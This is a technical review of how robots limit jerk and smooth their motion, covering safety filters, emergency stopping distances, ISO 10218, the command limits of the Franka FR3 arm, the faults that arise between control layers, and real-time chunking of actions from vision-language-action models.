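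The simulation can also be too slow for a real robot. An eight-second episode needed up to 1.59 s of computing with one industrial arm and up to 12.88 s with a four-armed version of the humanoid. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) does most of this work in advance. It simulates braking from many states, records whether the robot hits itself, and trains a network to predict whether a state is viable. The prediction is fast, but a wrong one could let the robot enter a state from which a collision is unavoidable.

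### What the guarantee covers

Hard constraints guarantee that the planned motion stays within the limits. The real motion stays within them only if the limits match what the robot can do and the low-level controller follows the plan closely.

The torque a motor can produce depends on its speed, because a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show in *VRA* (2026) that a fast joint may therefore be unable to reach a fixed acceleration limit when braking. The program then starts braking too late, even though its calculation is correct. Their method recalculates the achievable acceleration from the motor's voltage at every step.

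Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that uses fixed acceleration limits, testing both on a four-legged robot with wheels. In a two-legged jump, both methods worked but caused oscillation near the joint limits when the calculation assumed steps of 0.01 s. With steps of 0.05 s, the earlier method became unstable and failed, while the new one completed the jump within the limits. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a supplement to hard constraints, since it ensures that the motors can produce the planned acceleration but not that the joint will stop in time.

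Imperfect tracking also weakens the guarantee. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) notes that a barrier on commanded velocities protects the real robot only if the low-level controller corrects errors fast enough and the designer shrinks the safe region to allow for the remaining errors. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds such an allowance into its velocity filter. In Kiemel and Kröger's collision tests, tracking errors and gaps between checks reduced the required 1 cm distance between parts to 0.19 cm in the worst case.

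In simulation, Muraccioli and colleagues' filter eliminated all violations on the H1 humanoid. On the physical robot, the better of its two versions cut them by 92%, from 10.04 to 0.80 a second. Nearly all of that reduction was in torque, which the filter controls directly. Torque violations fell from 8.97 a second to zero. Velocity violations changed much less, from 1.05 a second without the filter to 0.80 with the better version and 1.32 with the other. The researchers attribute the remaining violations to errors in the robot's model and to a delay in estimating the forces when a foot hits the ground.

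Tracking errors affect the jerk limit more than any other. If a joint oscillates around its planned path at 7 Hz with an amplitude of 0.001 rad, this adds as much as 85 rad/s³ to the planned jerk. A plan that reaches its limit of 100 rad/s³ can then produce 185 rad/s³ in the joint. To keep the actual jerk below a limit, the designer has to measure the joint's motion and set the planned limit low enough to allow for the extra jerk.

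## Does smoother motion make a robot safer?

Lower jerk reduces some risks and increases others, so a jerk limit does not by itself make a robot safe. Smoother motion protects the robot's mechanism, but it lengthens an emergency stop and can either help or hinder the robot's balance. How hard the robot hits a person depends mainly on its speed, its mass and the shape of the part that makes contact.

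### Damage and loss of balance

The strongest argument for smooth motion is that it reduces damage to the robot itself. Raffin and colleagues found that abrupt commands made the tendons in their robot neck rub against the bearings.

The effect on balance is less clear. Jitter can shake a robot until it loses control, but after a push the robot may have to move a foot very quickly. Suppose the foot has to travel 0.4 m from rest to rest, and the jerk limit J is the only constraint. The shortest possible time is

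T = (32 · 0.4 / J)^(1/3)

or 0.29 s at 500 m/s³ and 0.63 s at 50 m/s³. If the robot's weight sits 0.9 m above the ground, its lean roughly triples in the extra 0.34 s.

In *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) faced this conflict on Atalante, a crutch-free leg exoskeleton for people with disabilities. The wearer moves with the machine, so both falls and vibration can harm them. Duburcq and colleagues warn that vibration can cause anxiety and, over time, injure patients with fragile bones.

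They trained the policy in simulation, with pushes to the pelvis that peaked at 800 N and lasted 0.4 s. To keep the motion smooth, they added terms to the loss, as in CAPS, rather than a penalty to the reward, because maximising the return will override any reward term that makes a fall more likely. They argued, however, that the original CAPS prevents the bursts of acceleration a robot needs after a strong push.

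Their temporal term adds up the absolute changes in the policy's outputs. This treats a burst more leniently than a squared penalty does:

| Change in one output | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten steps of 0.1 in one direction | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Ten flips between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The squared penalty is larger for the single jump than for the jitter, while the absolute penalty is larger for the jitter. The original CAPS formula doesn't square the change, so for a single joint it matches the absolute penalty. The advantage therefore applies mainly to versions of CAPS that square the change.

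In simulation, smoothing slowed learning slightly but did not lower the final reward. The knee commands lost their vibration but kept two sharp peaks that the robot needed to recover from pushes. The researchers pushed and kicked the physical exoskeleton while it carried various users and dummies. They describe the recoveries as reliable but judged them qualitatively, without reporting a success rate. The study shows that one policy can stand smoothly and still react fast. Because it compares this policy with one that had no smoothness terms, it does not measure how much the original CAPS term would have weakened recovery.

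Duburcq and colleagues also accepted some joint impacts to prevent falls. They ended a training episode if a joint hit its end stop at more than 0.6 rad/s but allowed slower impacts, because banning them all would have restricted the robot too much when it was trying to stay upright.

Later studies found similar conflicts. The heaviest action-rate penalty that Xie, Karol and Hodgins tested made a backflip impossible to learn, and steeper limits made Panchal and colleagues' humanoid follow its commanded speed less accurately. SmODE, which learns how heavily to filter in each state, could in principle smooth commands while a robot is standing and still respond quickly when the robot starts to fall.

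### The emergency stop

A robot moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² stops in 0.20 s and 0.10 m if full braking begins at once. With a jerk limit of 50 m/s³, the braking takes 0.1 s to build up and another 0.1 s to fade, so the robot needs 0.30 s and 0.15 m to stop. After 0.10 m, where it would have stopped without the limit, it is still moving at 0.69 m/s and has almost half of its initial kinetic energy.

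For a speed v, braking a and jerk limit J, the extra distance is v · a/(2J), provided that the robot reaches full braking. Here that is the distance the robot would cover in an additional reaction time of 0.05 s. A looser limit costs much less:

| Jerk limit | Time to stop | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 s | 0.100 m |
| 500 m/s³ | 0.21 s | 0.105 m |
| 250 m/s³ | 0.22 s | 0.110 m |
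| 100 m/s³ | 0.25 s | 0.125 m |
| 50 m/s³ | 0.30 s | 0.150 m |

The jerk limit adds more stopping time and distance if the robot is speeding up when it has to stop. At 1 m/s and accelerating at 5 m/s², a robot with the 50 m/s³ jerk limit needs 0.45 s and 0.34 m to stop.

The extra time also matters because a person may keep moving. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the two together cover 0.40 m before the robot stops if there is no jerk limit, and 0.60 m with the limit of 50 m/s³.

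A designer could keep that limit and run the robot more slowly. To stop within 0.10 m, the robot could not exceed 0.78 m/s, which would restrict its speed during all ordinary movement to allow for a rare emergency. Alternatively, the designer could add a separate stopping rule with a much higher jerk limit. Wear matters less under this rule because the robot seldom uses it. The stop command also has to bypass the policy and any low-pass filter. At 1 m/s, a filter delay of 80 ms alone would add 0.08 m to the stopping distance.

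The stopping rule still needs its own limit, because very hard braking can make a gripper drop its load or tip a mobile robot over. A walking robot may fall if its joints freeze, so its emergency stop may have to include a step or a controlled crouch.

A planner can also ensure in advance that a robot is able to stop. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) control an arm with a planner that predicts where a person's hand will move. Every plan must end with the arm at rest, so that the arm can stop before a predicted collision. The planner limits joint acceleration but not jerk. With a jerk limit, stopping would take longer, so the arm would have to slow down earlier or stay further from the person.

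### Do smoother policies collide less?

In one benchmark, the smoothest policies also had the fewest collisions, but only in simulation. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of action for a Franka arm trained to pick up or push a small block using a wrist camera: a step in the tool's position and orientation (its pose), a tool velocity, a step in each joint angle, and a velocity for each joint. Each policy issued 25 actions a second.

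By the end of training in simulation, the joint-velocity policies had the lowest jerk and the fewest collisions with the floor on both tasks. The researchers then ran 12 picking trials and 10 pushing trials with each kind of action on a physical arm. The values below are medians, except for the success rates, and jerk is in m/s³.

| Action | Picking success | Picking jerk | Pushing distance | Pushing jerk | Pushing collisions |
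|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose step | 42% | 26.9 | 0.050 m | 60.3 | 0 |
| Tool velocity | 0% | 24.6 | 0.000 m | 24.9 | 2.5 |
| Joint-angle step | 100% | 52.6 | 0.104 m | 24.4 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 100% | 16.0 | 0.405 m | 14.3 | 8 |

Joint velocity again had the lowest jerk of the four, but it had the most collisions in the pushing task. Azimi and colleagues attribute these mainly to forceful contact with the edges of the block. The joint-velocity policy also pushed the block almost four times as far as the next best, so it had more chances to hit something.

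The choice of action can affect jerk and collisions separately, so the simulation result does not show that low jerk prevents collisions. Azimi and colleagues attribute the low jerk to how the controller works. A joint's position is the running total of its velocity, and this summing smooths out rapid changes in the command. The position controller also multiplies errors by a larger gain, so similar changes in the command can produce larger jumps in torque.

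None of this requires the arm to avoid the floor, but both rewards included a term that discouraged floor contact, and some kinds of action may make avoiding the floor easier to learn. Policies that command the tool's pose or velocity need a further calculation to find the joint angles, and that calculation can produce abrupt joint movements in some positions.

The physical controllers also differed. Azimi and colleagues made the controller less stiff for the pose and joint-angle steps to prevent vibration, which also softened contacts. This could explain why those policies had fewer forceful collisions despite higher jerk.

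Speed may also have contributed to the difference in jerk. The joint-velocity policy took a median of 3.58 s to pick up the block, against 2.12 s for the policy using joint-angle steps. Slowing the same motion uniformly by that much would reduce jerk to about a fifth, but the joint-velocity policy had just under a third of the other policy's jerk. Duration cannot be the whole explanation, because a scripted pick that took 15.91 s had only 29% less jerk than the joint-velocity policy.

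A better test would vary only the jerk penalty or limit, keeping the kind of action and the controller the same, and compare collisions at equal speed and task progress.

### Why a smooth motion can strike hard

An arm moving in a straight line at constant speed has no jerk until it hits something. Suppose that it strikes a part of the body that compresses like a spring with stiffness k, and that the motors add no force during the impact. All the kinetic energy goes into the compression x:

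½ m v² = ½ k x²

The peak force is k · x, so

F = v · √(m · k)

where m is the effective mass, the mass a person would feel at the point of contact. With m = 5 kg and k = 10,000 N/m, the force is 224 N at 1 m/s and 56 N at 0.25 m/s. The jerk before the impact does not appear in the formula. Soft padding reduces k, and a rounded surface spreads the force over a larger area.

Engineers can use the same quantities to set speed limits. *Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that uses injury data from collision experiments to find the highest speed that avoids a chosen level of injury for a given body part, effective mass and contact shape. Lopez and colleagues credit the mechanical and control design of modern arms, rather than smooth motion, with keeping the probability of serious injury in a collision to 5% at speeds up to 2 m/s.

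A robot arm that traps someone's hand against a table can exert a dangerous force while motionless, with zero jerk. A strict jerk limit would also slow the release, because freeing the hand quickly requires a rapid change in motion.

Jerk limits can still prevent some injuries indirectly, for example by reducing vibration that would move a tool off its planned path. But the arm also needs a speed limit suited to its mass and shape, or a way to limit contact force.

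### What the safety standards limit

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Its headings list functions that monitor speed and limit stopping time and distance (ISO, 2025). Emergency, protective and normal stops have separate clauses. An annex gives a test for the maximum force of its Class I robots.

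Part 2 covers the whole workplace, including the tool and the object the robot carries. ISO moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, into this part. One annex covers the distance between a robot and a person, and another covers limits on contact.

The contact limits apply to pressure and force. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, says pressure matters most for sharp edges and force for broad or padded surfaces. The standard distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that pushes it away.

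Neither part has a heading about jerk. Jerk could still appear in a clause, but the headings suggest limits on speed, stopping, separation and contact. A strict jerk limit may make compliance harder, because a separation distance has to allow for the robot's stopping time, and in the example above the jerk limit increased that time by half.

The standard also treats safety as a property of the whole application. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a particular use of a robot can be collaborative. The introduction to Part 2 contrasts a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The bolt could still burn someone however smoothly the robot moved it.

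Many learning robots fall outside these rules. ISO excludes medical robots and aids for physically impaired people from both Part 1 and Part 2. Part 2 also excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. An exoskeleton such as Atalante or a humanoid in a home therefore needs other standards.

### How people respond to jerky motion

Jerk could affect safety by startling a worker, who may then pull back suddenly and hit something or move a hand into the robot's path. This risk is separate from whether the worker feels safe. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) distinguishes perceived safety, a person's subjective assessment, from absolute safety, and the two can differ.

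To study startle directly, Kirschner and colleagues had 29 participants answer a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. At some point the arm approached and stopped 0 to 25 cm from the tablet. It moved at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in another. Two observers then checked videos of the participants for signs of startle, such as rapid blinking, twitching or freezing.

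The researchers used the results to set a speed limit that depends on the distance to the person. In a follow-up test with 11 participants, the limit prevented involuntary movements in five of six cases. They list jerk among the factors that might cause such movements, but they varied only speed and distance. In the faster trials, the arm moved more slowly when it stopped further from the person, so those trials alone cannot separate the effect of speed from that of distance.

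Other studies measured opinions. In *Safe Spot* (2024), an experiment with a four-legged robot, some participants said that sudden and inconsistent movements made the robot unpredictable and made them feel less safe. These comments fit the idea that jerk frightens people, but a robot can also be unpredictable while moving smoothly. One participant, for example, complained that the robot sometimes stopped and sometimes kept walking.

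*Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) comes closer to testing smoothness. Participants did a cleaning task with a robot that used either a linear velocity profile or one that started and stopped gradually. Average ratings of likeability, intelligence, perceived safety and other qualities did not differ enough to indicate an effect. Some individual items suggested that gradual starts and stops might affect perceived safety, but confirming this would need a more focused study.

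Lopez and colleagues varied their arm's top speed and the distance it kept from people, then asked participants to rate it on scales such as smooth to rough and confident to hesitant. These changes significantly affected how socially acceptable participants found the arm. The experiment did not vary jerk separately, so it does not show how jerk affects people's impressions.

People do not typically move with the lowest possible jerk. *Integrated jerk as an indicator of affinity for artificial agent kinematics* measured an average jerk of 50,000°/s³ when people closed a finger and thumb, compared with 20,000°/s³ for a robot hand making the same grasp as smoothly as possible. The comparison is approximate, because one participant moved more slowly or over a smaller angle and averaged slightly less than the robot hand's minimum. The experiments examined people's affinity for an artificial hand's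 motion, not whether it startled them.

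## How are the approaches combined on real robots?

A designer can combine the approaches, because each corrects problems that the others don't. In a typical stack, a policy trained with a smoothness term outputs target angles, and an interpolator fills in the points between them. A filter then reduces high-frequency noise, a limiter clips any command that would exceed a limit, and the motor controller converts the result into torque.

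The Franka Research 3 (FR3), a seven-joint research arm, makes a good example because its manufacturer publishes the limits that every command must meet.

### What a commercial arm accepts

A program that controls the FR3 in real time sends it a command every millisecond. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives these limits for the joints:

| Quantity | Limit | Largest change in 1 ms |
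|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 2.62 to 5.26 rad/s | 0.0026 to 0.0053 rad |
| Acceleration | 10 rad/s² | 0.01 rad/s |
| Jerk | 5,000 rad/s³ | 5 rad/s² |
| Rate of change of torque | 1,000 N·m/s | 1 N·m |

The arm's control unit calculates the derivatives from successive commands by finite differences. If a derivative exceeds its limit, the unit aborts the motion and reports an error. The error for a jerk violation is called an acceleration discontinuity. From rest, the first command can move a joint by at most 5,000 × 0.001³ rad, or five millionths of a radian.

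The jerk limit applies when the program commands positions or velocities. For torque commands, the specification lists only the limit on how fast torque can change, so a designer whose policy outputs torques has to limit jerk some other way.

Even for position commands, the FR3's jerk limit is loose enough to let a joint go from zero to full acceleration in 2 ms. The 5 Hz tremor that would break the jerk limits on five of the KUKA arm's joints would barely pass the FR3's checks, with a peak acceleration of 9.9 rad/s².

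The velocity limit also shrinks near the ends of a joint's range. For the first joint, the limit on the way to the upper end is

v_max(q) = √(2 · 6.0 · (q_max − q)) − 0.66

but never more than 2.62 rad/s or less than zero. It starts to fall 0.90 rad before the end of the range. It is 0.44 rad/s at a distance of 0.1 rad, and zero over the last 0.036 rad. A simulation with a constant velocity limit would let the policy learn motions that the real arm aborts.

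### One command, layer by layer

Suppose a policy issues 50 actions a second, and its next action sets a resting joint's target 0.02 rad away. If the program sends this target straight to the arm, the commanded position changes by 0.02 rad in 1 ms, a speed of 20 rad/s, so the arm stops.

Adding the manufacturer's filter is not enough. Franka Robotics' *libfranka*, the software library that connects a program to the arm, applies a first-order low-pass filter with a default cutoff of 100 Hz. The filter's time constant is 1.6 ms, so it passes on more than a third of the jump in the first millisecond. The commanded speed is still at least 6.7 rad/s, which is above every joint's limit.

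This filter also barely reduces a policy's jitter. A policy that outputs 50 actions a second cannot produce an oscillation above 25 Hz, and the filter preserves 97% of the amplitude at that frequency. Suppressing jitter requires a much lower cutoff, which adds delay.

An interpolator converts the policy's 50 targets a second into 1,000 commands a second. Straight-line interpolation divides a 0.02 rad movement into 20 steps of 0.001 rad, which keeps the speed at an acceptable 1 rad/s. But the joint would have to reach that speed in 1 ms, which requires an acceleration of 1,000 rad/s². An online trajectory generator ramps the speed up and down instead. Under the FR3's limits, it needs about 0.09 s to move the joint 0.02 rad from rest to rest. The policy issues four more actions in that time, so the generator has to replan while the joint is still moving.

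The next layer, the limiter, handles commands that break a limit despite the planning. This can happen when a network fault keeps a command from arriving. The control unit then extrapolates the motion assuming constant acceleration, so the next command may look like a jump even though the original signal met every limit. The library's rate limiter adjusts such commands to avoid an abort, but the control unit still stops the motion after 20 missing commands in a row.

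A limiter is a poor substitute for a trajectory generator. According to Franka Robotics' *Function franka::limitRate*, the joint-position version takes the new command, the last commanded position, velocity and acceleration, and the limits on the derivatives. If a limiter with these inputs simply clipped each command to the nearest allowed value, it would respond to the bare 0.02 rad jump by accelerating the joint at 10 rad/s² all the way to the target. The joint would arrive at 0.63 rad/s, overshoot by about 0.02 rad, and do the same on the way back, so the command would oscillate around the target about four times a second.

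Franka Robotics warns that limiting a discontinuous signal can easily make the arm unstable. It recommends switching off both the filter and the limiter for the first tests of a new controller, so they cannot hide a rough signal. The limiter in ros2_control, widely used robot control software, applies its jerk limit only while the command is speeding up, in either direction. Its developers chose this to prevent oscillation, but it leaves jerk uncapped during braking.

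Engineers also need to check whether the limiter is running. A copy of the *libfranka* guide describes it as on by default, but Franka Robotics' *CHANGELOG* says the company turned it off by default in September 2022. The company's *Class Robot* reference page for programmers warns that the limiter "could distort your motion".

The motor controller comes last. On many robots it runs thousands of times a second, so it can correct a deviation from the planned path long before the policy's next action. But it follows whatever path it is given, so it also reproduces any tremor in the plan.

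Only training the policy can produce a gentler way of doing the task or, without adding delay, remove a tremor that stays within the limits. This can take longer than the reward curve suggests. In a webinar for the company Humanoid, Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin recommended training walking robots two to five times longer than seems necessary. Because the task terms are large, the total reward levels off once the robot has learned the task, but the small smoothness penalties continue to improve the motion.

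### Faults between the layers

Layers that work well separately can interfere when combined. A common cause is a limiter that runs on the robot but not in the training simulation. If a simulated joint can follow any command instantly, the policy learns to correct errors with jumps in its commands. On the FR3, a joint's velocity can change by only 0.2 rad/s between two actions of a 50 Hz policy, so the correction arrives late. The policy then responds to the remaining error with another, possibly larger correction.

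The remedy is to run the same limiter in the simulation. As with a filter, the policy also needs the limiter's internal state as input. This state is the last commanded position, velocity and acceleration of each joint, or 21 numbers for seven joints.

In Kiemel and Kröger's collision tests, the protection intervened less than half as often when it was also active during training. Because this protection replaces whole motions, the gain from training with a jerk limiter could be larger or smaller.

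Morgenstein advises starting with an idealised robot and adding realism in steps, because a policy may never learn the task on a heavily restricted one. Another option is to train a first policy without the restrictions, then train a second to imitate it under the real robot's conditions. This advice comes from experience with legged robots, not from a controlled comparison. The advice is compatible with Kiemel and Kröger's result as long as the limiter is active by the end of training.

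Clipping causes another problem when it gives different actions the same effect. For example, the FR3's first joint has a torque limit of 87 N·m. With a controller stiffness of 300 N·m/rad, any target more than 0.29 rad from the current angle produces the full torque. Targets 0.4 and 0.8 rad away therefore produce the same motion and the same task reward, so the policy cannot learn which is better. If exploration noise scatters the targets around the current angle with a standard deviation of 0.5 rad, 56% of the random actions reach the torque limit.

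Morgenstein describes this as the usual result of high stiffness: the policy mostly explores full force in one direction or the other, and becomes jittery. His rule of thumb is to set the stiffness so that a position error equal to the joint's full range commands the maximum torque, and to set the damping to about a twentieth of the stiffness value. A joint with a range of 5.8 rad and a limit of 87 N·m would have a stiffness of 15 N·m/rad and a damping of 0.75 N·m·s/rad. Such a soft controller follows position targets poorly, so the robot has to produce the commanded torque accurately.

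Kiemel and Kröger's mapping of actions onto allowed accelerations avoids the same problem. Morgenstein also warns that hard constraints harm training and recommends soft ones throughout. His torque example supports this for clipping, but not for constraints that preserve the differences between actions.

A policy's commands can also reach or exceed a limit almost constantly. If a joint already accelerates as hard as the limiter allows, the policy can't make it accelerate harder to respond to an unexpected disturbance. Engineers can detect this by recording how often the limiter changes a command. The limiter in ros2_control returns a limiting factor, which is 1.0 when it has not changed the command, so a program can count how often the factor differs from 1.0. ROS's *joint limits interface*, by contrast, overwrites the controller's command, so the engineer has to save the original to compare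 the two.

The pattern of interventions matters as well as their number. At 1,000 commands a second, 600 interventions in a minute affect 1% of commands. Lost commands may be the cause if the interventions are scattered, but if they form one unbroken run of 0.6 s, the policy is probably commanding more than the arm can do. No single percentage separates good policies from bad ones, because some tasks, such as Kiemel and Kröger's speed test, reward working at the limit.

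A penalty on the command before limiting can also leave oscillation caused by the limiter unpenalized. In the overshoot example, the policy's target jumps once and then stays constant, so the action-rate penalty is zero after the first step even though the limited command keeps swinging. Penalizing changes in the limited command, or in the measured joint motion, corrects this.

That change brings a new loophole, because the penalty no longer depends on how far beyond the limit the policy's action lies. A second term can close it:

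p[t] = ‖u[t] − u[t−1]‖² + c · ‖a[t] − u[t]‖²

Here a is the policy's action, u is the command after limiting, and c is a weight. The second term is zero when the limiter leaves the action unchanged, so it penalizes only the part of the action that the limiter removes. Suppose the previous command was 0, the policy outputs 1.0 and the limiter allows 0.1. The first term is then 0.01 and the second is 0.81c. The designer has to find a value of c that discourages the policy from constantly pushing against the limiter but still lets it use the robot's full range.

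### Why sequences of actions join badly

Vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA, are often too slow to compute actions one at a time. According to *DiscreteRTC* (2026), a robot typically needs a new action every 20 to 50 ms, while a version of OpenVLA optimised for speed takes 321 ms. These models therefore often output chunks of several consecutive actions. The model computes the next chunk either while the robot carries out the current one or after it finishes.

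The joins between action chunks are a source of jerk. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to pass an obstacle. The old chunk goes above the obstacle and the new one goes below it. Each is a good plan, but switching between them halfway causes a violent jump. The new chunk is also based on an observation that is out of date by the time the model finishes generating the chunk.

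The robot can wait for each new chunk, but the pauses slow it down and alter its motion. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that waiting does not remove the jumps either, although they become worse when the robot keeps moving during the computation.

Averaging the overlapping chunks reduces the jump but can produce an action that belongs to neither plan. In the obstacle example, averaging a path above the obstacle with one below it can send the robot straight into it. When Black and colleagues added 100 or 200 ms of delay to a real two-armed robot, both versions of averaging made it oscillate strongly enough to trigger its protective stop.

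Interpolation inserts extra actions between the end of one chunk and the start of the next. VA11Hall's *Optimization of Piper Robotic Arm Motion Control via lerobot Transplantation* combines it with a moving average on a Piper arm and reports much smoother motion and moderately better grasping, but gives no measurements. Interpolation also takes time. Under the FR3's acceleration limit, closing a gap of 0.05 rad takes at least 0.14 s, or seven actions at 50 actions per second.

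The same post describes a loss term that penalises the difference between each predicted action and an 11-step moving average of the sequence. This can smooth the actions within a chunk, but it doesn't directly reduce the jump between chunks because it doesn't compare one chunk with the next.

### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues developed real-time chunking, which makes each new chunk continue the old one. It works with models that start from random noise and turn it into a chunk of actions over several steps. While the robot carries out the old chunk, the program generates the new one as follows:

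1. It estimates how many actions, d, the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready. To be cautious, it takes the longest of the recent delays.
2. It treats these d actions as fixed, because the robot will have carried them out by then.
3. At each step of the generation, it steers the new chunk towards the old one, with full weight on the fixed actions and less on later ones.
4. It leaves the actions beyond the end of the old chunk free.

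The decreasing weight lets the model respond to new observations without changing its strategy abruptly. For example, with chunks of 50 actions, a delay of 6 and a new chunk after every 25 actions, the weight is 1 for the first six actions, 0.88 for the seventh, 0.19 for the sixteenth and zero from the twenty-sixth on.

Real-time chunking needs no retraining. In tests with the π0.5 model, it increased computing time per chunk from 76 to 97 ms. Black and colleagues compared it with waiting and with averaging in 480 trials of six two-armed tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match and folding shirts. They measured the share of a task completed per unit of time. This rate did not fall with real-time chunking when they added 100 or 200 ms of delay, but it fell steadily with waiting. With real-time chunking, the robot also made fewer mistakes, and it completed tasks sooner than with waiting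 even after they subtracted the pauses.

*World Action Models in Real Time* (Cai, Liu and Rong, 2026), a later comparison, was less favourable. It tested six methods on a two-armed robot that takes 10 actions a second. The model predicts 24 actions at a time, with a total delay of about 8 actions, or 0.8 s. The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the methods, with five trials per task.

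| Method | Picking from a conveyor | Block into slot | Food into microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for each chunk | 20 | 72.5 | 96 |
| Switch abruptly | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Blend finished chunks | 40 | 37.5 | 80 |
| Blend during generation | 80 | 27.5 | 80 |
| Train the model to continue a chunk | 96 | 70 | 96 |

Real-time chunking, the sixth method, scored only 30 on the conveyor task. Cai and colleagues attribute the low score to the extra computing time, which lengthens the delay. In an offline test, the new chunks also differed substantially from the old ones over the actions that should have been fixed. The method steers the generation without forcing the new actions to match the old ones, so jumps can remain.

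Delay relative to chunk length does not explain why the two studies disagree. The delay was about a third of a chunk in Cai and colleagues' study and nearly the same in Black and colleagues' hardest test (16 actions out of 50). But it lasted 0.8 seconds in the first and about 0.3 seconds in the second, and the studies also used different models and robots.

The most successful method overall was a form of training-time real-time chunking. During training, the model receives the actions the robot has already committed to and learns to continue from them. This requires retraining but adds no computing time on the robot. The robot finished the slot task in 12.1 s, compared with 19.4 s with waiting. The scores of 70 and 72.5 are too close to rank after five trials.

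Smoothness can also reduce precision. Blending during generation gave the lowest jerk on the microwave task but the worst score on the slot task, because a compromise between two placements can miss the slot.

These methods depend on a good estimate of the delay. If the real delay is longer than estimated, the robot enters the new chunk at the wrong point and its position jumps. Cai and colleagues say no blending can repair this jump. Continuing the old chunk can also be the wrong response when an obstacle suddenly appears. None of the methods guarantees a jerk limit, so an arm like the FR3 still needs a trajectory generator or limiter below them.

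### Matching approaches to requirements

| Requirement | Suitable approach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed limit | Trajectory generator or allowed range of accelerations, with a check for position limits | Covers the planned motion only, and allows tremor within the limits |
| Fast reaction | Smoothness term in training, with little filtering and loose hard limits | Smoothness is not certain in unfamiliar states |
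| No retraining | Mild filter or trajectory generator; real-time chunking for action chunks | The policy has not learned to allow for the added delay or restrictions |
| Least tuning | Hard limits taken from the manufacturer's specification | The limits may be too loose to prevent tremor |
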